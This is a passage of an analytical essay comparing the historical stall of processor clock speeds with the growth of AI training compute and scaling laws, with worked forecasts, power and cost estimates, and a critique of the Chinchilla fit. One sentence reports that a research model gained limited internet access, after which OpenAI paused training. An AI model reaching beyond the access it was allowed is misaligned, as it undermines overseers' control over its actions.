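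Forecasts of how much solar power the world would use were also cautious. In a scenario meant to be favourable to renewable energy, the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. It had recently raised this from 11 percent, so by its own later estimate the first figure was too low. Farmer and Lafond compared the scenario with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 percent a year for thirty years and supplied 0.22 percent of the world's energy, while total energy use grew by 2.6 percent a year. Solving

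0.0022 × 1.425^*t* = 0.2 × 1.026^*t*

gives 13.7 years, so solar would supply a fifth of all energy, not only electricity, by 2027. They offered this as a point of comparison and warned that production departs from steady growth more often than cost does. With 2027 only weeks away, solar is still far short of a fifth. The agency had underestimated solar, but extending the growth rate overestimated it by much more.

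Other energy trends broke outright. Coal plants became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. A forecast of nuclear output made in 1980 from past growth would have been far too high. Expert judgement also did badly, underestimating the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly found that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had been poor at picking breakthrough technologies. It suggested that forecasters might do better by watching how a technology becomes economically feasible, often through rapid improvement in components such as computer chips.

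### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

NetBurst is relevant to a long-running argument about how to forecast. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) distinguished two methods. A forecaster taking an inside view works out in detail how something operates and predicts from that, while one taking an outside view ignores the details and assumes it will behave as similar things, its reference class, have in the past.

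Processor speed was one of Muehlhauser's examples. On an outside view, speed had risen for decades across several kinds of hardware and would probably keep rising through the next hardware change. On an inside view, energy use per computation was not falling as fast as computations per second were rising, so the trend would run into heat problems around 2005. Muehlhauser noted that the trend broke in 2004 for that reason. From this and other cases, Muehlhauser concluded that outside views work best when the reference class has similar causes, as when an author uses the time other textbooks took to estimate how long a new one will take. Inside views work best when people understand the causes well and have few comparable cases.

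The first objection in the comments was that this sounded like hindsight. The commenter asked whether anyone had predicted the break in advance and whether the field had accepted the prediction. They would count the case as a success for the inside view only if nearly all the experts who reasoned from causes had predicted the break, and had not made the same prediction before and been wrong.

NetBurst fails both tests. Gelsinger warned about power and still predicted 20 to 30 GHz, and Intel had already passed some of the limits that its engineers named in 1998. Nickel, who looked into the question for Muehlhauser, found warnings that the trend might break but nobody who had predicted that it would. Another commenter, a software developer, recalled that everyone in their circles expected clock speeds to hit a limit at a few gigahertz, because light travels only 15 cm in one cycle of a 2 GHz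 clock. The developer was writing years later, and gave signal delay as the reason when the main one was power.

Part of Muehlhauser's case still holds despite the objection. Borkar's published figures implied a clock speed of only a few gigahertz under a realistic power budget, so the inside view contained the right answer. The experts had a sound causal model but did not turn it into a forecast. This is evidence for doing the calculation, and much weaker evidence for trusting experts who say they have done it.

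Forecasting is harder when a situation is new, and Muehlhauser quotes two writers on AI who disagree about how to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks outside views stop working when the underlying causes change, because people then only argue about which past cases count as similar. He would instead try to picture the causal process and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. The economist Robin Hanson replies that new theories are "way too easy" to generate, so forecasters in unfamiliar situations should rely on concepts that have proved useful elsewhere.

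Both worries apply to NetBurst. A forecaster in 2001 could have compared the 10 GHz projection with Intel's earlier clock speed forecasts or with the industry's escape from the power limits of the 1980s, and both comparisons supported the projection. *The outside view isn't magic* argues that disputes over which comparison to use end once people have a model that explains the phenomenon. For clock speed, that model was Dennard scaling, and it made the 1980s a poor comparison because this time no replacement circuit was ready. But the model settled the choice of comparison only for people who believed that no replacement would turn up.

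Data on 51 products help explain why causal models so rarely beat simple trends. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared a plain time trend with Wright's law, which includes a possible cause of falling costs, experience in production. Wright's law did only about as well as the time trend, even though the paper supplied it with the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

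The algebra shows why. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, then *x* is proportional to e^(*gt*), and Wright's law becomes

cost ∝ e^(−*wgt*)

which is a plain exponential trend with *m* = *wg*. While the cause grows steadily, a forecaster who knows about it gains nothing over one who only extends the line. The two forecasts separate when production speeds up or slows down, and Nagy and colleagues wrote that their database did not contain enough such cases to tell the two laws apart. Good average results for extrapolation therefore come mostly from periods when the causes were steady.

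Clock speed followed the same pattern. While voltage fell by 30 percent with each process generation, a forecaster who knew the physics would have agreed with one who just extended the trend. They would have disagreed only about what would happen once voltage stopped falling. This suggests that forecasters can extend a trend, but should also find out what has to keep changing for it to continue and check whether that is still changing.

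Muehlhauser advised combining several outside views, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for any specific causal knowledge. His example is choosing a restaurant based on reviews, a friend's opinion and one's usual tastes, then changing plans after eating a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. This is sensible, but he does not say in the post how large the adjustment should be. One way to decide is to estimate the probability that the trend will break.

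### A forecast with a chance of a break

Suppose a quantity has been growing by a factor of 4 each year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 4⁵, or 1,024. If there is a 10 percent chance at the start of each year that growth falls permanently to a factor of 1.5 a year, the chance of no break in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, total growth depends on when the break comes.

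| Break at the start of | Probability | Calculation | Total growth (times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0% | 1.5⁵ | 8 |
| Year 2 | 9.0% | 4 × 1.5⁴ | 20 |
| Year 3 | 8.1% | 4² × 1.5³ | 54 |
| Year 4 | 7.3% | 4³ × 1.5² | 144 |
| Year 5 | 6.6% | 4⁴ × 1.5 | 384 |
| No break | 59.0% | 4⁵ | 1,024 |

The median is still 1,024, the same as straight-line extrapolation gives. But there is a 41 percent chance of a lower result, and a 10 percent chance of growth by a factor of only about 8, less than a hundredth of the median. A forecaster who publishes only the median hides these risks. Unlike the errors of a random walk, the errors here all fall below the median.

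The assumed slowdown, from growth of 4 times a year to 1.5 times a year, is not extreme. On a logarithmic scale, the slower rate is 29 percent of the faster one. In the two years after November 2002, clock speed grew at about 32 percent of its old rate, and then it stopped growing.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly chance:

| Yearly chance of a break | Chance of no break in five years | Median growth (times) | Average growth (times) | Chance of growth below 100 times |
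|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1,024 | 980 | 3% |
| 2% | 90% | 1,024 | 937 | 6% |
| 5% | 77% | 1,024 | 818 | 14% |
| 10% | 59% | 1,024 | 647 | 27% |
| 20% | 33% | 144 | 393 | 49% |

The median forecast stays the same until the yearly chance of a break reaches about 13 percent. At that point a break within five years becomes more likely than not, and the median drops abruptly. Two forecasters can therefore publish the same median forecast even if one thinks a serious shortfall is nine times as likely as the other does. A longer horizon can also bring a break into the median forecast. At 10 percent a year, the median outcome over ten years includes a break in year 7, and total growth is about 21,000 times, compared with just over a million times if the trend never breaks.

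### Setting the yearly chance

One source of evidence is Farmer and Lafond's 53 series on other technologies, which add up to about 1,000 years of data. If 10 percent of trends broke each year, most of the 53 would have broken during their records, and longer records would not have improved the forecasts as they did. "Several" clear breaks in 1,000 years suggest a rate nearer 1 percent. The sample favours trends that lasted, and noise hides smaller breaks, so a few percent a year is a more cautious starting point for an ordinary technology.

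A trend's age gives another estimate of the chance that it will break. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard rule of thumb for a forecaster who knows nothing else. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). The clock speed trend was about ten years old in 2000, so the rule gives 8 percent. Gelsinger had three decades of data on transistor counts, for which the rule gives 3 percent. The rule correctly rates the clock speed trend as more likely to break, but a single pair of trends is not enough to test the rule.

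Knowing what could cause a break can change the estimate much more, and can also show when a break is most likely. In Borkar's projection, leakage was trivial for two process generations and unmanageable by the fifth, so a constant yearly chance of a break describes it badly. In the invented example, if the chance is 2 percent in each of the first two years and 30 percent in each of the next three, the chance of no break is 33 percent and the median is 144, the same as with a constant 20 percent. But the chance of growing only about eightfold falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, which is a large difference for someone deciding what to build next year.

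To justify a figure as high as 30 percent, a forecaster should be able to name the input that is running out, estimate when it will run out, and explain why the usual substitutes will not arrive in time. Thompson and colleagues had done most of this for leakage by 1998. The general fact that no exponential trend lasts forever is not a reason to depart from the base rate.

Trends also break upwards. Clock speed growth picked up after stalling in the 1980s, and Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. If accelerations are as common as slowdowns, forecasts that allow only for slowdowns will be too low on average. A forecaster can correct for this by adding a branch with faster growth and estimating its own yearly probability from the same kinds of evidence.

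## Could AI training compute run into a comparable limit?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown much faster than clock speed ever did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, an increase that would have taken clock speed almost 27 years at its 1990s pace.

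The uncertainty range for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 operations and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25.

### The factors behind the growth

Training compute is a product of three factors:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × training time

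Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown in large models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly. The two numbers differ because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models.

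Training time is the factor that most resembles pipeline depth. A developer who trains for three months rather than one gets three times the compute from the same chips. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^*g* each year, and that the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date, so its result is proportional to

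*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times. Then e^*g* is 4.05, *g* is 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and should reach that length in about May 2027, though the 90 percent interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If methods improve 6 times a year, which is a more recent estimate, the best length is under 6 months, and the trend passed it in early 2026.

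If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. That is a mild slowdown, since the new rate is 79 percent of the old one on a logarithmic scale. By comparison, shorter pipeline stages had accounted for about half of the growth in clock speed.

Lower numerical precision, one source of growth in speed per chip, is also limited. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones does about twice as many operations per second for the same power. Developers can halve the precision again, to 4 bits, but only a few halvings are possible before they reach a single bit.

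The number of chips a company can use depends on how many the industry makes and what share of them the company can get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, together had 15 to 20 percent. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, so part of its growth came from taking a larger share. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's compute kept tripling, a combined share of 20 percent would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does.

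Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed once, from about 6 times in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since, according to Epoch AI. If spending stopped growing, training compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. The performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI had earlier found about the same doubling time for training compute before the deep learning era. A fall in training compute growth from 5 times a year to 1.5 is therefore a realistic bad case.

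### Three forecasts since 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as its "AI and Compute" study, reported that the largest experiments used 300,000 times as much compute as in 2012. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5 times a year. OpenAI thought it worth preparing for the consequences if the trend continued, but did not promise that it would. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) questioned how long such growth could last.

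The "AI and Compute" trend had already failed by 2021. A post that year, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, calculated that a training run on the trend line would be about 100 times as large as the run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Nobody had attempted a run that large. GPT-4 came close to that size two years later. By July 2025 the trend would have doubled another 15 times and reached 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4 took.

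Part of the failure was a measurement problem. OpenAI's trend line ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used most of its compute on simulated games. Epoch AI found that this model and a closely related one are enough to distort the record, making growth look faster before them and slower afterwards. Excluding them leaves a smaller change in growth to explain. The forecast still did badly because the trend it extended was too steep from the start.

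In *AI and Compute*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) expected growth in training compute to slow and thought that the slowdown might have begun. Their reasons included the cost of training and the limited supply of chips. They extended OpenAI's trend, much as Borkar had extended Intel's, and concluded that if the trend held, by the end of 2025 training a single model would take every graphics chip in every data centre for three years.

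That calculation has held up, even though companies have since bought enormous numbers of chips. If the trend had continued from its 2021 level, the largest training run in December 2025 would have used about 2.7 × 10^30 operations. The world then had working AI chips equivalent to about 16 million NVIDIA H100s, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format. All of them together would have needed more than five years to complete that run. Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but growth was far from over, since the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

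Epoch AI addressed a more useful question in 2024 by estimating how large a training run physical constraints would allow by 2030. The table gives its ranges. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Latency is the minimum time each training step takes, no matter how many chips share the work.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
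| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, reaching 2 × 10^29 operations. It found that power would likely be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. It left open whether anyone would pay for training on that scale.

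Nobody can fully score this forecast for another four years. So far, growth of 4 times a year from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10^26 operations for July 2025, which is almost exactly what Grok 4 took. Data centre construction has also kept up. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, about what Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 in 2024, they could complete 1.4 × 10^28 operations in nine months, nearly 30 times what Grok 4 took.

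### The best models need not be the largest

It is hard to know whether any developer has attempted such a run. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had little data on closed models after early 2025.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rare inside figure for training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were more capable than any before them, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If training compute had grown 5 times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 operations by late 2026, more than 80 times as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan attributed the difference to rapid algorithmic progress.

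In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a commenter who makes such estimates had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one family of Claude models, but now thought it had taken about half as much hardware as that guess implied. The same commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Earlier, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be "much bigger".

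OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes it to a change in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model skills after it has learned to predict text. Post-training had usually taken about a hundredth of the compute. New methods then made it much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using them could still spend $2 million on post-training, cut spending on the first stage from $200 million to $20 million, and match the earlier model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year.

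This source of growth may also be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by 10 every four months. If post-training started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training, it would match pre-training in eight months. Any further increase would then be as expensive as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its old trend, though perhaps only briefly.

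The size of these models is also weak evidence of a shortage, because total spending kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold each year. Developers also use compute to run experiments and serve customers, so they can buy much more without enlarging any single training run.

### Power and cost in 2030

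A forecaster can repeat Borkar's power calculation for training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good starting point because Meta published the details of its training run. The run took 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. Epoch AI estimates 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts.

If training compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run in July 2030 takes

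5 × 10^26 × 5⁵ = 1.6 × 10^30 operations

or 39,000 times as many as Llama. Power rises much less. Chips have been getting 1.28 times as efficient each year, a factor of 4.4 over six years. The 8-bit format gives another factor of 2, and spreading the run over nine months gives 3.8. Together these make a factor of 33:

27 megawatts × 39,000 / 33 = 32 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. Training compute grows fivefold each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so over five years the cost rises by a factor of (5/1.49)⁵, or about 430, to $210 billion. That covers nine months' use of the chips. If chips last three years, as Lohn and Musser assumed, buying them costs about four times as much.

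| Growth per year | Operations in July 2030 | Power (gigawatts) | Cost of the run ($ billion) | Cost of the chips ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.6 × 10^30 | 32 | 210 | 850 |
| 4 times | 5.1 × 10^29 | 10 | 70 | 280 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^29 | 2.5 | 17 | 66 |

Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that the best-supplied American company could devote about 8 gigawatts to one run in 2030. The fastest line requires four times that, compared with an excess of 10 to 20 times in Borkar's projection. Limiting the run to 8 gigawatts lowers compute growth only to about 3.8 times a year, and limiting it to 2 gigawatts lowers it to 2.9. Because the trend is so steep, even a large error in the power estimate changes the growth rate fairly little.

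The starting point matters more. If training compute starts at Kaplan's figure of 10^26 in December 2026 and grows fivefold each year, training in July 2030 would need only about 0.65 gigawatts, less than some single sites will have long before then.

For the industry as a whole, the extrapolation looks much less plausible. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each. At that rate, the world's 16 million H100 equivalents needed about 18 gigawatts. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year and chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, power use will nearly double annually and reach about 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts that the United States generated in 2023.

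### Which limit would come first?

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable. That averages 114 gigawatts, which is already a doubling but far below 500 gigawatts. The agency cited slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment as constraints, and found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Its record of forecasting solar power is a reason for some caution, but this projection would have to be too low by a factor of more than four for the industry's trend to continue to 2030.

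Part of the difficulty is that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while a large expansion of the power supply takes three to five. Companies can get around a slow grid with existing technology, though at higher cost, by generating electricity on site or spreading a training run across several regions.

Chip production depends on advanced packaging, the step that joins each processor closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as well as on transistor size. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks of 2025, and the International Energy Agency still listed both as in short supply in November 2026. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, which suggests that demand already exceeded supply. Manufacturers can expand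 their factories, so these bottlenecks probably affect the pace of growth more than its eventual extent.

Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI estimated in May that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and was taking most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Those companies had been raising their capital spending about 70 percent a year. If all AI spending grew that fast and world output barely changed, AI spending would reach 1.7 percent of output in 2027, 5 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030. Like leakage in Borkar's projection, it would go from minor to unsustainable in a few steps. Even 70 percent annual growth in spending would not keep the leading developers' compute growing fourfold each year once they could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. By Epoch AI's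 estimate, spending would then have to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI started to speed up the economy dramatically.

Growth in training compute could also slow if lenders lost confidence, even if power and chips were still plentiful. In late November 2026, according to Reuters, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

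Data is the least certain constraint. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and thought that images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. Making the best use of compute means enlarging the model and its data together, so compute rises with roughly the square of the data. Compute can therefore grow 5 times a year with only about 2.2 times as much data each year, but a fiftyfold uncertainty about the data supply becomes an uncertainty of several thousandfold about the largest possible training run. A shortage of data would stop the projected growth in compute from Grok 4 in mid-2028 at the low end of that range, and would not limit it this decade at the high end. Text written by AI models could also add to the supply.

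Developers can also decide to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both interruptions are short. If training compute is growing fivefold a year, a six-week delay leaves it 17 percent below trend, about the same as the Pentium 4's shortfall in the summer of 2003.

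A longer slowdown is under discussion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supported the idea but preferred other measures, partly because developers could game a measure of text prediction. Kaplan warned that limiting only the first stage of training might push developers to do more in the second. A limit on text prediction would also restrain compute only indirectly, since better methods reach the same prediction error with fewer operations.

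### Better methods as a substitute for compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same one, and estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. That is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. For example, Epoch AI's calculation of the longest useful training run used a central figure of threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold.

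Compute multiplied by efficiency is a rough measure of progress, often called effective compute. With compute growing 5 times a year and efficiency 6 times, effective compute grows 30 times a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year and efficiency growth didn't change, effective compute would still grow 9 times a year, which is 65 percent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew only 3 times a year both before and after the slowdown, the figure would be 56 percent. Intel had no comparable second source of growth, and single-thread performance slowed sharply when clock speeds stalled.

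This assumes that efficiency would keep improving without more compute, which is doubtful. Researchers test new methods by training models, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI systems now do part of that research, and running them also takes compute.

Many improvements also make a big difference only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Efficiency estimates that span years of growing compute count some of the benefit of scale as a benefit of better methods, so they overstate the gains that would continue if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this distortion is small in the companies' own figures, because they probably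 remeasure every few months and compute changes little in between. Ho and colleagues compared models across a much longer period, so their sixfold estimate is more susceptible to it.

Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that substitution works in practice, at least for a few years. But Anthropic found its better methods while its spending on compute was quadrupling every year. Nobody has yet seen how fast methods improve when that spending is flat.

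### A well-documented limit on a poorly documented trend

Training compute has grown in a similar way to clock speed. Developers have lengthened training runs, used shorter number formats, taken a larger share of the world's chips and moved compute into post-training. Each of these changes can add to growth for some years and then largely stops doing so, as happened with shorter pipeline stages. A forecaster who projects that total training compute will keep growing fivefold a year is assuming that all these sources of growth continue or that something replaces them.

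Intel could not spend its way past subthreshold leakage, but AI developers can buy more electricity and memory chips, and borrow more money, if revenue from their models justifies the price. Growth in training compute could therefore slow well before it reaches any physical limit, if investors or governments wanted it to. Desktop clock speeds did not resume their old growth after 2004, but training compute could, because a company that stops buying chips for two years can start again.

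The public also has different information than it did in 2002, when anyone could read a Pentium 4's speed on its box but the estimates of leakage were in engineering papers. For AI, newspapers cover grid connections, bond issues and data centre sites, but most developers keep their training compute secret. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute among different uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Until others do the same, outsiders may see a shortage of power or money years ahead and still not know whether the growth in training runs has already slowed.

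## Can AI scaling laws fail in the way the clock-speed trend did?

A forecast of training compute estimates how many operations developers will use in a given year. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how model performance improves with the number of operations, and it contains no dates. Either can fail without the other. If growth in compute slowed from 5 times a year to 1.5 times, a tenfold increase would take 5.7 years instead of 1.4, and models would improve more slowly even if the scaling law still held. Compute could also keep growing while each tenfold increase improved performance less than the law predicts.

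Clock speed stalled because smaller transistors no longer allowed much faster clocks, even though Intel kept shrinking them. NetBurst is therefore a closer parallel for scaling laws, which describe how much models improve with more compute, than for the supply of chips and power.

### The gain from ten times more compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 14 percent would have a loss of about 1.97.

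The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted this formula to the final losses:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

The table gives their values beside those of a later re-fit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, which corrected an error.

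| Symbol | Meaning | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of parameters | – | – |
| *D* | Number of training tokens | – | – |
| *E* | Irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| *A* | Size of the penalty for a limited model | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *a* | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| *B* | Size of the penalty for limited training data | 410.7 | 2,085 |
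| *b* | How fast that penalty shrinks as the data grows | 0.28 | 0.366 |

*E* is above zero because nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. With the re-fitted values, the formula gives

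loss = 1.817 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute and divides it evenly, so that the model and the data each grow by the square root of 10, or 3.16 times. Then

loss = 1.817 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921

The loss falls by only 2.7 percent, and the typical probability given to the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. But the part of the loss that training can remove falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, and each further tenfold increase removes a third of what remains of that part.

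### Three fits in four years

The first widely used version of these laws led to different advice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted pure power laws with no *E*. Loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.050) over as much as eight orders of magnitude, and the paper reported no sign of deviation at the upper end.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that developers should spend most new compute on larger models. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on just 300 billion tokens.

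Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tests. By the re-fitted formula, a model balanced this way could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the disagreement between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. These can be half the total in a model of 20 million parameters but hardly matter in a very large one. Kaplan and colleagues studied models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so the missing share shrank across their range and made the best model size seem to grow faster with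 compute than it did.

Pearce and Song took the 2022 formula, left embedding parameters out of the count, and simulated models of the sizes used in the 2020 study. The best model size then grew as compute raised to a power between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They also trained five tiny models, and the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both power laws described the small models well, but their predictions differ widely at larger scales. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger.

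Kaplan and colleagues showed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their rule, training data grew so slowly with compute that loss could eventually fall no faster than compute^(−0.03), but their compute law predicted that it would fall as compute^(−0.050). The two curves crossed at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and they guessed that Transformer language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 was later trained with more than 20 times as much compute, and developers got past the crossing point by adding data faster than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. Like Borkar in 1999, Kaplan and colleagues had shown that several trends were incompatible, but not which would fail.

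The 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues also contained a fitting error. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from one of its charts and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Their formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the 2022 paper.

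The error also made the result look more precise than it was. The 2022 paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data with a more exact method and found an interval more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50.

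The error was easy to miss near the data, since at Chinchilla's size the original formula, unrounded, gives a loss of 1.92 and the re-fit gives 1.97. But the formulas have different values of *E*, the lower limit on loss. With 20 tokens per parameter, the loss predicted by the original formula drops below 1.817 at about 3 × 10^25 operations, a little more than GPT-4's training took. According to the re-fit, no amount of compute can achieve that loss on the same text.

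### What could play the part of leakage?

The equivalent of leakage current in a scaling law would be a term that hardly affects the small models researchers use to fit the law but dominates at the scale they want to forecast.

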